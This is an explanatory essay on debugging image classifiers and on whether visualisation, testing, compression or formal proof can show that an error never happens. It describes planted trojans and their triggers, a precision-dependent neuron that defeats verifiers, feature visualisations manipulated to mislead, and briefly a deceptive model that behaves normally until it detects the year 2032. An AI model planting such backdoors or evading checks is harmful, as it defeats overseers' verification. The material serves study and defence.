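# Debugging a neural network and proving it correct: what visualisation, compression, testing and proof can show about an error that must never happen

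## What it means to show that a network never makes an error

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers, and no programmer writes rules for the task. Networks make mistakes, and engineers find and repair these mistakes using tools that show what a network responds to or how its parts work together. Researchers disagree about whether the same tools can also show that a given mistake will never occur. A network that recognises road signs from a car's camera, for instance, must never take a pigeon for a stop sign, since braking hard for a bird may cause a crash.

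Neural networks and proofs of program correctness both go back to Alan Turing. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, recounts that Turing described a simple learning machine, an ancestor of the neural network, in 1948, and a year later proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the factorial of its input. Turing could rely on the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has such a definition of a stop sign in a photograph, so a proof about a sign recogniser has to start from a narrower property.

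### How a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each possible label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture is a list of 784 numbers, one for each of its 28 × 28 pixels, ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour photograph is represented the same way, but with three numbers per pixel.

The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer does two things to it. It multiplies the list x by a matrix W of fixed numbers, the weights, and adds a second list b of fixed numbers, the biases. The result, Wx + b, is a new list in which every entry is a weighted sum of the old entries plus a constant. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

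ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A neuron is one weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and it is "on" when its output is above 0 and "off" otherwise. A very small network in Albarghouthi's book doubles its input, adds 1 and applies ReLU, so it computes max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives 0.

The ReLU step makes the network piecewise linear. Without it, a stack of layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication, and the classifier could only separate its labels with flat boundaries. ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Inside any one region the same neurons stay on, so the whole network computes a plain weighted sum. Across a border, some neuron switches on or off and the weighted sum changes. A region can be extremely small, and its weighted sum can be very different from the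 one in the next region.

The last layer produces the scores, and the label with the largest score is the network's answer. Many classifiers also pass the scores through a function called softmax, which replaces each score s by exp(s) divided by the sum of exp over all the scores. The results are positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the answer.

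Training sets the weights, which no one writes by hand. It usually starts from random weights, runs the network on photographs that people have labelled, and computes a number, the loss, that grows as the scores depart from the labels. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a file of weights, and no line in it refers to pigeons. Because training lowers an average, it does little to correct rare mistakes. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that minimising expected loss leaves language models open to highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs. The same reasoning applies to photographs. A mistake on one training photograph in a million hardly changes the average, and a mistake on a photograph outside the training set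 does not affect it at all.

### Finding an error and ruling one out

Debugging a neural network means finding, explaining and repairing particular errors. To start, engineers need only one witness, an input on which the network makes the forbidden error, such as a photograph of a pigeon that it classifies as a stop sign. They can then look for the pixels or neurons that raised the stop-sign score, and retrain the network or edit its weights.

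A correctness claim is a different sort of thing. It states that a network meets a requirement on every input in a stated set, with no exception. The stated set is the domain of the claim. If P stands for the set of pigeon inputs, the claim about the car reads:

for all x in P, the network does not output "stop sign"

A single counterexample refutes this sentence, but correctly labelled pigeons prove it only if they include every member of P. Albarghouthi illustrates the point with a program that adds 1 to its input, and with the claim that the result is at most 1 for every input up to 0.1. The claim holds for inputs of 0, −1 and −1,000, but it is false because the program returns 1.1 for an input of 0.1.

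Research papers state such claims in two equivalent ways. *DNNV* (2021), which presents a framework for neural network verification, uses a "for all" form, in which every input that meets a precondition must lead to an output that meets a postcondition. The task is to prove or falsify that claim. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) uses a "there exists" form, in which the task is to determine whether any input meets the precondition and leads to an output that meets a second condition. If the second condition describes the error, the answer "no such input exists" means that the network never makes the error on inputs that meet the precondition.

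Fixing every known error does not show that a network never makes one. Suppose engineers find ten pigeons that the network misreads, trace the cause and retrain until all ten come out right. They now know of no pigeon that the network misreads, but they know only as much about the other pigeons as they did before, or slightly less, since the weights have changed. High accuracy isn't enough either, because a network that is right on 99.98 per cent of pigeons still misreads the rest.

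A verifier is a program that tries to prove claims such as "this network never makes this error". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every claim it returns as true is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. They observe that a plain search for bad inputs, set up to answer "true" whenever it finds none, is complete, provided it searches the program actually in use. If no bad input exists, the search can't find one. The search isn't sound, because it also answers "true" when a bad input exists and it missed it. Debugging tools used as evidence of safety have the same limitation. The errors they find are real, but a failure to find any may only reflect where they searched.

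### What a proof needs

Proving the pigeon claim requires a defined P, a forbidden output, a method that covers all of P, and the exact model that runs in the car.

P has to be a set of lists of numbers, because the network receives only lists of numbers. Albarghouthi argues that people use deep learning for tasks like recognising cats precisely because they cannot define such tasks mathematically, which makes full correctness unrealistic. They can often define a narrower P. For example, P can be every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a particular photograph of a dog. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, Albarghouthi gives a P in plain measurements, which includes every situation where the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the network's own aircraft is fast and the other one is slow.

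The forbidden output is easier to state. The network outputs "stop sign" when the stop-sign score is larger than every other score, so under the claim this must never happen. The network need not output "pigeon", and one that labels every pigeon a paper bag would still satisfy the claim. This weaker claim leaves less to prove, since only one kind of mistake has to be impossible. P and the forbidden output make up the specification.

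Covering all of P is simple when P is small. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can try them all. The average accuracy across 151 trained networks was 99.92 per cent. Because every input was tested, this figure has no sampling error, and it shows that at least some of the networks make errors. Gross and colleagues found this exhaustive check infeasible for inputs longer than four numbers. It is far less feasible for pictures. If each pixel of an MNIST picture takes one of 256 grey levels, the number of possible pictures has 1,889 digits. Any method that covers a domain of that size has to reason about whole regions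 of inputs at once. This is called formal verification, which means computing a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification on a whole domain, or finding a witness against it.

A proof about one set of weights does not apply to the network after it is retrained, and it may not apply to the same weights on another machine. Mathematics treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0 if it works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts before it adds.

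Szász and colleagues turned this quirk into an attack. They planted a neuron whose output depends on the machine's numerical precision in an MNIST classifier, and wired it to spoil the labels at the wrong precision. The classifier got 98.11 per cent of test digits right at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on networks with this flaw, and none detected it. The verifiers' proofs were true of the network on paper but didn't cover what the program would do in use. The experiment doesn't make existing proofs worthless, because an honest engineer would not plant such a neuron and rounding in an ordinary network usually shifts the scores very little. But a correctness claim has to cover the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. Szász and colleagues think this is feasible where the machine always performs the same operations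 in the same order and the verifier follows that order and the machine's rounding rules.

### The argument against explanation as proof

The case against using explanation tools to show that an error never happens fits in three lines.

1. An explanation tool examines some of a network's inputs, or some of its parts.
2. A rare error can lie in the inputs or parts that the tool did not examine.
3. So a clean result from an explanation tool cannot exclude the error.

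The evidence for premise 1 comes from what the tools do. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 300 works on explaining the inner parts of networks, and the limits it lists fit the premise well. A common method runs a collection of images through the network and picks out those that activate a given neuron most strongly. What it can find depends on how diverse the collection is and how good its labels are. Another method synthesises images that push a neuron to an extreme. It needs no collection, but it still produces only a handful of images out of everything the neuron might respond to.

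Researchers can also examine individual neurons. Switching a neuron off and watching what changes gives evidence about causes, though Räuker and colleagues note that the effect can vary with the context and with which other neurons are off. Researchers can also compute how sensitive a score is to small changes in a neuron's output, but this kind of explanation holds only as far as the local linear approximation behind it. In a piecewise linear network, that approximation is exact within the current region and gives no information about neighbouring regions. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a simple description of such a neuron is more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

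None of this counts against using the tools for debugging. Räuker and colleagues see a major advantage in using them this way, because a test set measures performance only on the inputs somebody thought to collect, while a person who studies the inside of a network can look for flaws nobody had listed. The three-line argument shows that finding no errors doesn't prove there are none, and it still holds if "a test set" replaces "an explanation tool".

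Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably dispute premise 1 and ask for a tool that examines everything. One such proposal is to list every feature that a network represents and check each for safety, where a feature is roughly one thing in the input that the network keeps track of. This assumes that a network's computation breaks down fully into such features. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the weaker versions of this assumption are probably true and the strong versions probably false. If so, a complete list of features could still miss some of the computation, and premise 1 would stand.

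A careful explanation that turns up nothing alarming cannot exclude an error, but it may well be evidence that an error is less likely. How much less likely is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the error can ever happen, which is what a correctness claim is about.

### A toy network with a hidden error

Premise 2 needs only a possibility, and a network that fits on one line is enough to supply it. The toy network scores pictures as stop signs from two inputs, redness x1 and featheriness x2, each between 0 and 1. Its stop score is

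s = x1 − 2·x2 − 0.1 + 200·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98)

and it outputs "stop sign" when s is above 0. Pigeons are the inputs with x2 of at least 0.5. The correctness claim is therefore that s is never above 0 when x2 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x1 lies anywhere between 0 and 1.

This is an ordinary ReLU network, apart from its small size and hand-picked weights. Neither input is ever negative, so x1 equals ReLU(x1) and x2 equals ReLU(x2). The network therefore has one hidden layer of three neurons, ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98). The score is the sum of their outputs, weighted by 1, −2 and 200, plus a bias of −0.1.

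The first three terms of the formula look like a sensible rule, in which redness counts for a stop sign and feathers count against it twice as heavily. On pigeons, the sum of these terms is largest when redness is highest and featheriness lowest, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where it is 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the network consisted of these terms alone, this calculation would prove the claim.

The last term causes the problem. It is 0 unless redness and featheriness add up to more than 1.98, which happens only in the far corner, where a picture is almost as red and as feathery as possible. There, the weight of 200 makes the last term outweigh the others.

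| Redness x1 | Featheriness x2 | First three terms | Last term | Score s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | stop sign (correct) |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | not a stop sign |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | not a stop sign |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −1.09 | 0 | −1.09 | not a stop sign |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | −1.095 | 2 | 0.905 | stop sign (error) |
| 1 | 1 | −1.1 | 4 | 2.9 | stop sign (error) |

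The score moves further below 0 along the diagonal from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.99, 0.99), so the answer appears increasingly secure. However, the network gives the wrong answer just 0.005 further along the diagonal.

The size of the error region follows from a little algebra. Let a = 1 − x1 and b = 1 − x2 be the distances from the corner. Where the last term is active, the formula simplifies to

s = 2.9 − 201a − 198b

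so the network errs wherever 201a + 198b is less than 2.9. That is a right-angled triangle in the corner, with sides of 2.9/201 ≈ 0.0144 and 2.9/198 ≈ 0.0146 and an area of about 0.000106. Pigeons occupy a rectangle of area 0.5. The triangle takes up about 0.000211 of it, or one pigeon in roughly 4,700 if pigeons spread evenly over the rectangle.

A person who examined only inputs outside the corner would describe the network as "redness minus twice featheriness, minus a little". The third neuron is on for only one pigeon in 2,500, and the description would be exactly right for all the others, but someone relying on it would miss the error. Because this example is contrived, it would take evidence from real systems to show how often trained networks contain anything similar.

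The figure of one in 4,700 depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs are spread evenly. Among pigeons whose redness and featheriness both exceed 0.98, the network misreads about 26 per cent. A reddish sunset, or a camera with faulty colour balance, could push many ordinary pigeons towards that range. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, say that one reason to care about failures too rare to show up in random samples is that a shift in the inputs can make them much more likely. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same work, used the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, tests on everyday inputs would have little chance of catching it. Heavy use also matters, even when the inputs don't shift. Parulekar and Liu, who study outputs with probabilities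 between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, point out that it can make such outputs eventually certain.

### Three positions

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about what to aim for.

- Explanation serves debugging, and guarantees come only from formal methods on bounded domains.
- Understanding can itself become proof, as in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as converting an explanation into a formal guarantee.
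- The attainable goal is an estimated probability of the error, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, would base on heuristic arguments that stay open to revision.

People who want to turn understanding into proof in effect deny premise 1. They think an explanation can account for a whole network if the proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* rejects this as a long-term goal for large networks, because worst-case assumptions about every interaction between parts make the guarantee too loose. Estimating the probability of an error instead is compatible with both premises, but it doesn't show that the error never happens. For the toy network, one in 4,700 would be an excellent estimate, but the network would still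 classify the pigeon at (1, 1) as a stop sign.

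## Experiments on visualisation: which bugs it finds and which it misses

Visualisation covers every method that shows people what a network, or one of its parts, responds to. If engineers inspect a network this way and see nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the network is fine or the method missed something. Researchers therefore test the methods with planted bugs, which are flaws they put into a network on purpose, and count how often a tool or the people using it find them. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers that are small and old by today's standards, so their exact percentages are only of historical interest. The visualisation methods work on any network whose gradient a computer can calculate, which includes nearly all current ones.

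### How the methods work

A heat map shows where a small change to a picture would most affect one of the network's scores. For each number in the picture, software computes how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. These rates make up the gradient, and one backward pass through the layers computes them all, using the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. The software then overlays the sizes of the rates on the picture, with larger ones shown brighter.

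For a typical pigeon, such as one with redness 0.3 and featheriness 0.7, the toy network's gradient is (1, −2), which matches the sensible-looking part of the formula. The gradient is the same for all but 0.04 per cent of pigeons, and an engineer who saw it would probably approve.

Gradients of real networks look noisy, and researchers have invented many refinements. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared fifteen methods. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the gradients. Guided Backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats each ReLU. LIME and SHAP fit a simple, readable function to the network's behaviour around the picture. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline picture, often all black, and moves in a straight line to the real one. Its value for input number j is

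(xj in the picture − xj in the baseline) × (average of the gradient's j-th entry along the line)

All of these methods give every input number a relevance score, and the field calls them feature attribution.

Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, which may be a neuron, a group of neurons or an output score. It starts from random noise rather than a photograph. The software computes how the unit's activity depends on each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activity, and repeats this until the activity stops growing. This process is gradient ascent on the image, with the network's weights held fixed. Extra penalties keep the image from turning into static. If the unit responds to feathers, the result should be a dreamlike image full of feathers.

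Feature synthesis uses the same climb to look for errors. The investigator chooses a wrong output, such as "stop sign", and the software searches for a patch that produces this output when pasted into many different photographs. It tries the patch at random positions and under random distortions, so that the patch can't succeed through a fluke of one photograph. Some versions adjust the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which makes the patches look more like objects.

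### Four planted bugs and 54 testers

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps against four kinds of bug. To create one of them, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network then told skies from forests with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures with no animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the network's answers and the heat maps, then said on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. A network without bugs got a median rating of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients.

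| Planted bug | What the heat maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| The background gives the label away | Emphasis on the background | Hesitated (medians 2, 2 and 3) |
| One training label in ten is wrong | Nearly the same map with the right label as with the wrong one | Rejected the network because of its wrong answers |
| Weights reset at random, starting from the top layer | Hardly any change in Guided Backpropagation and its relatives | Rejected the network because of its wrong answers |
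| Pictures of a kind absent from training | Maps that often looked like those of a properly trained network, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently | Rejected the network because of its wrong answers |

The maps succeeded only on the background bug, and how well they did depends on which ideal map they are compared with. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map's similarity to an ideal one on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Scores ran from 0.78 to 0.98 when the ideal map took its brightness from the method's own map of the empty background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.1, when the ideal map was a plain mask of the background.

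For the other three bugs, the testers did not need the maps, because the wrong labels were enough for them to judge the network. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the task, since people who know dogs can see for themselves that a label is wrong. The background bug is closer to what an engineer faces when looking for a hidden error. Most testers noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

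A map can also look convincing without carrying any information about the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020) describes earlier checks in which many methods drew nearly the same map after researchers had reset all of a network's weights. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no network. People notice outlines too, so such a map matches what a person would have picked out. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Those who had seen uninformative maps with the examples did worse than those who had seen no maps.

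### Cues that nobody suspects

In the background experiment, the researchers knew about the bug and looked at pictures that contained it. An engineer checking a new network may not know what bug to look for or which pictures contain it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image.

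To recreate her situation, they trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

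When the picture contained the tag, the heat maps of the faulty hand network highlighted it fairly well, with similarities to the ideal map of 0.65 to 0.81. The other pictures had no tag to highlight, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty network's maps of them with a normal network's, and concluded that the maps gave no sign of the bug. That conclusion is open to some argument, because the maps did differ: for three of the four methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and a difference between two maps doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

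The maps also raised false alarms. When a normal network that ignored the tag was given tagged pictures, its maps still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag. A tag that appears bright on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the heat-map methods detected background blur, even when the researchers looked for it.

Two hundred people then rated networks on the same five-point scale, half of the conditions with a warning about possible cues and half without. Without a warning, the faulty network got a median of 4 from people who saw only its answers and 3 from people who also saw explanations of any kind. The explanations lowered confidence a little, but no group's median was low enough to count as a rejection. With a warning, the group using concept activation rejected the network, giving it a median of 2. In this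 method, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as a tag, and measures how strongly the network's score depends on it, so it worked for people who already knew which concept to test.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this result. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective.

A more recent method can find a cue that is missing from the misclassified picture. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a coloured patch on training pictures of sheep. The network came to rely on the patch and mistook sheep without it for cows. A heat map of a misclassified picture could not show the patch, because the picture didn't contain it. The researchers traced the error to the training pictures that had influenced it most, and to the regions that mattered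 in them, which revealed the patch. The method needs a known error to start from and works only if the cause is visible in the training data.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a more favourable result for ordinary heat maps. Its method adds up the relevance of named parts of the scene, such as person, rock or water, over many pictures of people doing things like diving and fishing. The totals showed, without special test pictures, that a network trained on less biased pictures gave more weight to the person and, in general, less to the surroundings. Someone still has to judge which parts ought to matter. For pigeons, the method might reveal a general habit of relying on red backgrounds, but an error on one pigeon in 4,700 would be too small to notice in the totals.

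### Synthesising the trigger

Feature synthesis doesn't need a picture that contains the cue. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on trojans, which are planted bugs that make a network give a particular wrong answer in response to a particular trigger. They planted twelve in an image classifier with 1,000 labels by altering some of its training images, about one in 3,000 for most triggers.

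Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify pictures as "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Four were styles that changed the texture of the whole picture, for example to jellybeans. The last four were everyday objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network classify it as "cicada" 30.8 per cent of the time. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have been unlikely to reveal the trojans.

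Casper and colleagues first tested sixteen heat-map tools on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, which made the task easier. Most of the tools still struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector did. In his thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper (2024) adds the more basic objection that such tools explain decisions on specific examples, so they cannot help diagnose a bug without data that triggers it.

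Casper and colleagues then tried nine ways of synthesising images from scratch. They gave each method the wrong label as its target, generated 100 images per trojan, and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. One hundred people per method looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, which adjusted an image generator, 47 per cent chose correctly. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods together and got 49 per cent right.

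That average combines very different results for different triggers. With all the images in view, people identified the everyday objects 81 per cent of the time on average, the patches 58 per cent and the styles 7.5 per cent. They would have done better on the styles by guessing, so the images must have misled them. Most of the methods search for a patch to paste into a photograph, which would explain the failure, since a style isn't confined to one place in the image.

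Visualising neurons inside the network did not help. Casper and colleagues picked the ten neurons in the layer before the output that most affected the target label, and visualised each one. People got 12 or 24 per cent right with these images, depending on how the software drew them, and 12 or 37 per cent with images that raised the output score. Casper and colleagues think that groups of neurons usually carry a trigger together, and that images of single neurons add distractions.

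These figures may overstate how well the methods work. Training tends to imprint a trojan strongly, so Casper and colleagues suspect that ordinary bugs are harder to find. Picking from eight options is also easier than recognising an unknown trigger unaided. But twelve trojans are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues don't regard failure on them as strong evidence that a tool is worthless.

A year later, a public contest used the same benchmark. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes five entries, which competed to beat the 49 per cent and to find four more trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. The organisers call the benchmark a basic sanity check for interpretability tools. One entry, FEUD, came from a research programme on trojans. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), FEUD recovers a trigger, then uses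 an image generator and a text description to make it recognisable. The report lists as an advantage of recovering triggers that it gives investigators evidence other people can examine.

### What the theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that refining one large family of heat-map methods cannot fix them. Poor experimental results alone could not show this, because they may only mean that nobody has invented the right heat map yet. The methods in this family, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have two properties that users like. They are complete, meaning that the relevance scores add up to the difference between the network's score for the picture and its average score over the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the network's score is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input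 gets the relevance that its own function would get alone.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a network's score changes when one input moves a little, and has only the relevance scores to go by. The user's rule has a sensitivity, the chance of saying "yes" when the answer is yes, and a specificity, the chance of saying "no" when it is no. Bilodeau and colleagues take both in the worst case over all the networks that might be in front of the user, and prove that

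sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1. The proof uses the fact that you can change how a piecewise linear network behaves on inputs far from the picture until the relevance score takes any chosen value, without changing how the network behaves near the picture. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near the picture can therefore have the same relevance score.

In the toy network, Integrated Gradients can wrongly suggest that feathers play no part in an error. For the misread pigeon at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the third neuron is off for the first 99 per cent of the line from the baseline to the pigeon and on for the last 1 per cent. The average gradient for featheriness is therefore 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 198 = 0, and for redness it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 201 = 3. Integrated Gradients gives redness a relevance of 3 and featheriness a relevance of exactly 0. These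 correctly add up to 3, the rise in the stop score between the two points. But featheriness does contribute to the error, since lowering it from 1 to 0.985 reduces the score from 2.9 to −0.07 and removes the error.

The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (201, 198), which correctly shows that both inputs matter greatly there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows how much inputs matter for small enough changes, but not for larger ones.

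Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They propose querying the network many times instead of using a heat map. For ten inputs and a network whose score cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a photograph has thousands.

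*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a limit on ranking inputs by importance. When inputs are correlated, as redness and an octagonal outline are in pictures of stop signs, equally good networks can rely on different ones. No ranking can then be complete, the same for every network and accurate about what each one relies on.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations display an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by less than half a percentage point. The paper also reports a test on an unaltered network. If a synthetic cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it ought to activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those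 from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of other things did.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what someone could learn from perfect visualisations. If a person knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the unit's activity for both, they can guess the midpoint of the two activities for any other image and be wrong by at most half the difference between them. The paper proves that no rule guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every unit and every rule, there is another unit with the same two images and the same two activities, on which the rule is wrong by at least half that difference for some image. A better guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the unit computes a straight-line function of a single input.

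Reducing the weight of 200 in the toy network to 80 produces such a pair. The highest score over all inputs is then 0.9, for the perfectly red and featherless picture at (1, 0), and the lowest is −2.1, at (0, 1). Deleting the third neuron changes neither these points nor their scores. But the network with the neuron mistakes the pigeon at (1, 1) for a stop sign, with a score of 0.5, while the network without it never misreads a pigeon.

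The theorem is a weaker objection to using visualisation to check a correctness claim, because that doesn't require predicting the score of every image. Knowing the highest stop score among pigeon images would be enough to settle the claim. But gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, which may not be the highest.

### What a find proves and what an empty search proves

Few of these critics want to give up visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues call it useful for analysing the inside of a network, and recommend it for exploring but not for confirming. Casper and colleagues advise engineers to combine methods, since one often succeeds where another fails. Morcos and Leavitt would use visualisation to form hypotheses and then test them by other means. For debugging, this defence seems largely right, because a tool that finds half the bugs is well worth running and engineers can check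 whatever it finds.

The toy network shows that a search may need a lot of luck to find an error. Suppose a search starts from the pigeon at (0.3, 0.7) and raises the stop score in small steps, staying among pigeons. It follows the gradient (1, −2) to the edge of the pigeon region at (0.4, 0.5), then moves along the edge to (1, 0.5). The score there is −0.1 and no small step raises it, so the search stops without finding an error. It would end at (1, 1) only if it started where the third neuron is already on, which is true of one pigeon in 2,500.

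Exciting the third neuron works much better. While the neuron is off, its output is flat at 0, so the software has to raise the ReLU's input, x1 + x2 − 1.98, instead. Starting from the same pigeon, the search moves to (0.6, 1) and then to (1, 1), where the stop score is 2.9, so it has found a witness. Casper and colleagues saw the opposite in their real network, but the toy network has only three hidden neurons, and one of them causes the whole bug.

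The witness refutes the correctness claim for these weights, even if the method that produced it is unreliable, because anyone can run the network on (1, 1) and check. The input must also belong to the domain. That is easy to check for the toy network, whose domain has an exact definition, but with a synthesised image somebody has to decide whether it still shows a pigeon. One of the nine methods that Casper and colleagues tested partly avoids this problem by pasting in pieces of real photographs. A suspicious heat map suggests which input to build next, such as a bird in front of bamboo, but it is not yet a witness, given the false alarms over hospital tags.

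The more often a method finds a type of bug, the more an empty search lowers the probability that the network contains one. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a network contains a certain type of bug, and runs a search that would expose half of such bugs. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5.3 per cent. But the engineer usually doesn't know which type of bug to expect, and if it resembles the style triggers, which people identified less often than they would have by guessing, the chance hardly falls at all.

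## Experiments on compression: whether a simpler copy can stand in for the network

The toy network has only three hidden neurons, so a few lines of algebra settle every question about it. A photograph classifier can have millions of weights, too many to work through by hand. Compression replaces a network, or the account of how it works, with something smaller that behaves nearly the same. Engineers compress networks mainly to save memory, energy and time, but a smaller copy is also easier to read and to prove things about, which makes compression attractive for correctness claims. Whether a proof about the copy carries over to the original depends on the residual, the part of the network's computation that the copy leaves out.

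### Shrinking the network and shrinking the account of it

Pruning, quantisation and distillation all produce a smaller model that can run in place of the old one. Pruning sets some weights to 0 or removes whole neurons, usually those that seem to matter least. Its most common form, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to 0. Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer digits, for example as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The new model can be another neural network or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the redness above 0.6?".

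To understand a network, researchers often simplify their description of it rather than the network itself. They may claim that a small part of the network, a circuit, produces a given behaviour. To test this, they hold everything outside the circuit at fixed values, often 0 or an average (known as patching), and check whether the output stays the same. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers inside a layer as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, a person can name each feature. Program extraction goes further and turns the whole network into ordinary computer code.

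### What it takes to carry a proof over

The inference that all these methods invite is short.

1. The copy never makes the error.
2. The copy behaves nearly the same as the original.
3. So the original never makes the error.

"Nearly the same" is too vague to support the conclusion. Let f(x) be the original's stop score, g(x) the copy's, and r(x) = f(x) − g(x) the residual. Suppose that, for some margin m,

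g(x) ≤ −m and r(x) ≤ m, for all x in P

Adding the two gives f(x) ≤ 0 for every pigeon, which is the correctness claim. Both conditions must hold on the whole domain. In a classifier with many labels, where each of the copy's scores may be off by up to δ, the copy's stop-sign score must be at least 2δ below some other score on every pigeon.

Now suppose an engineer prunes the toy network by running it on 1,000 random pigeons and removing any hidden neuron that never switches on. The third neuron is on for one pigeon in 2,500, so the chance that it stays silent throughout is

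(1 − 1/2,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.67

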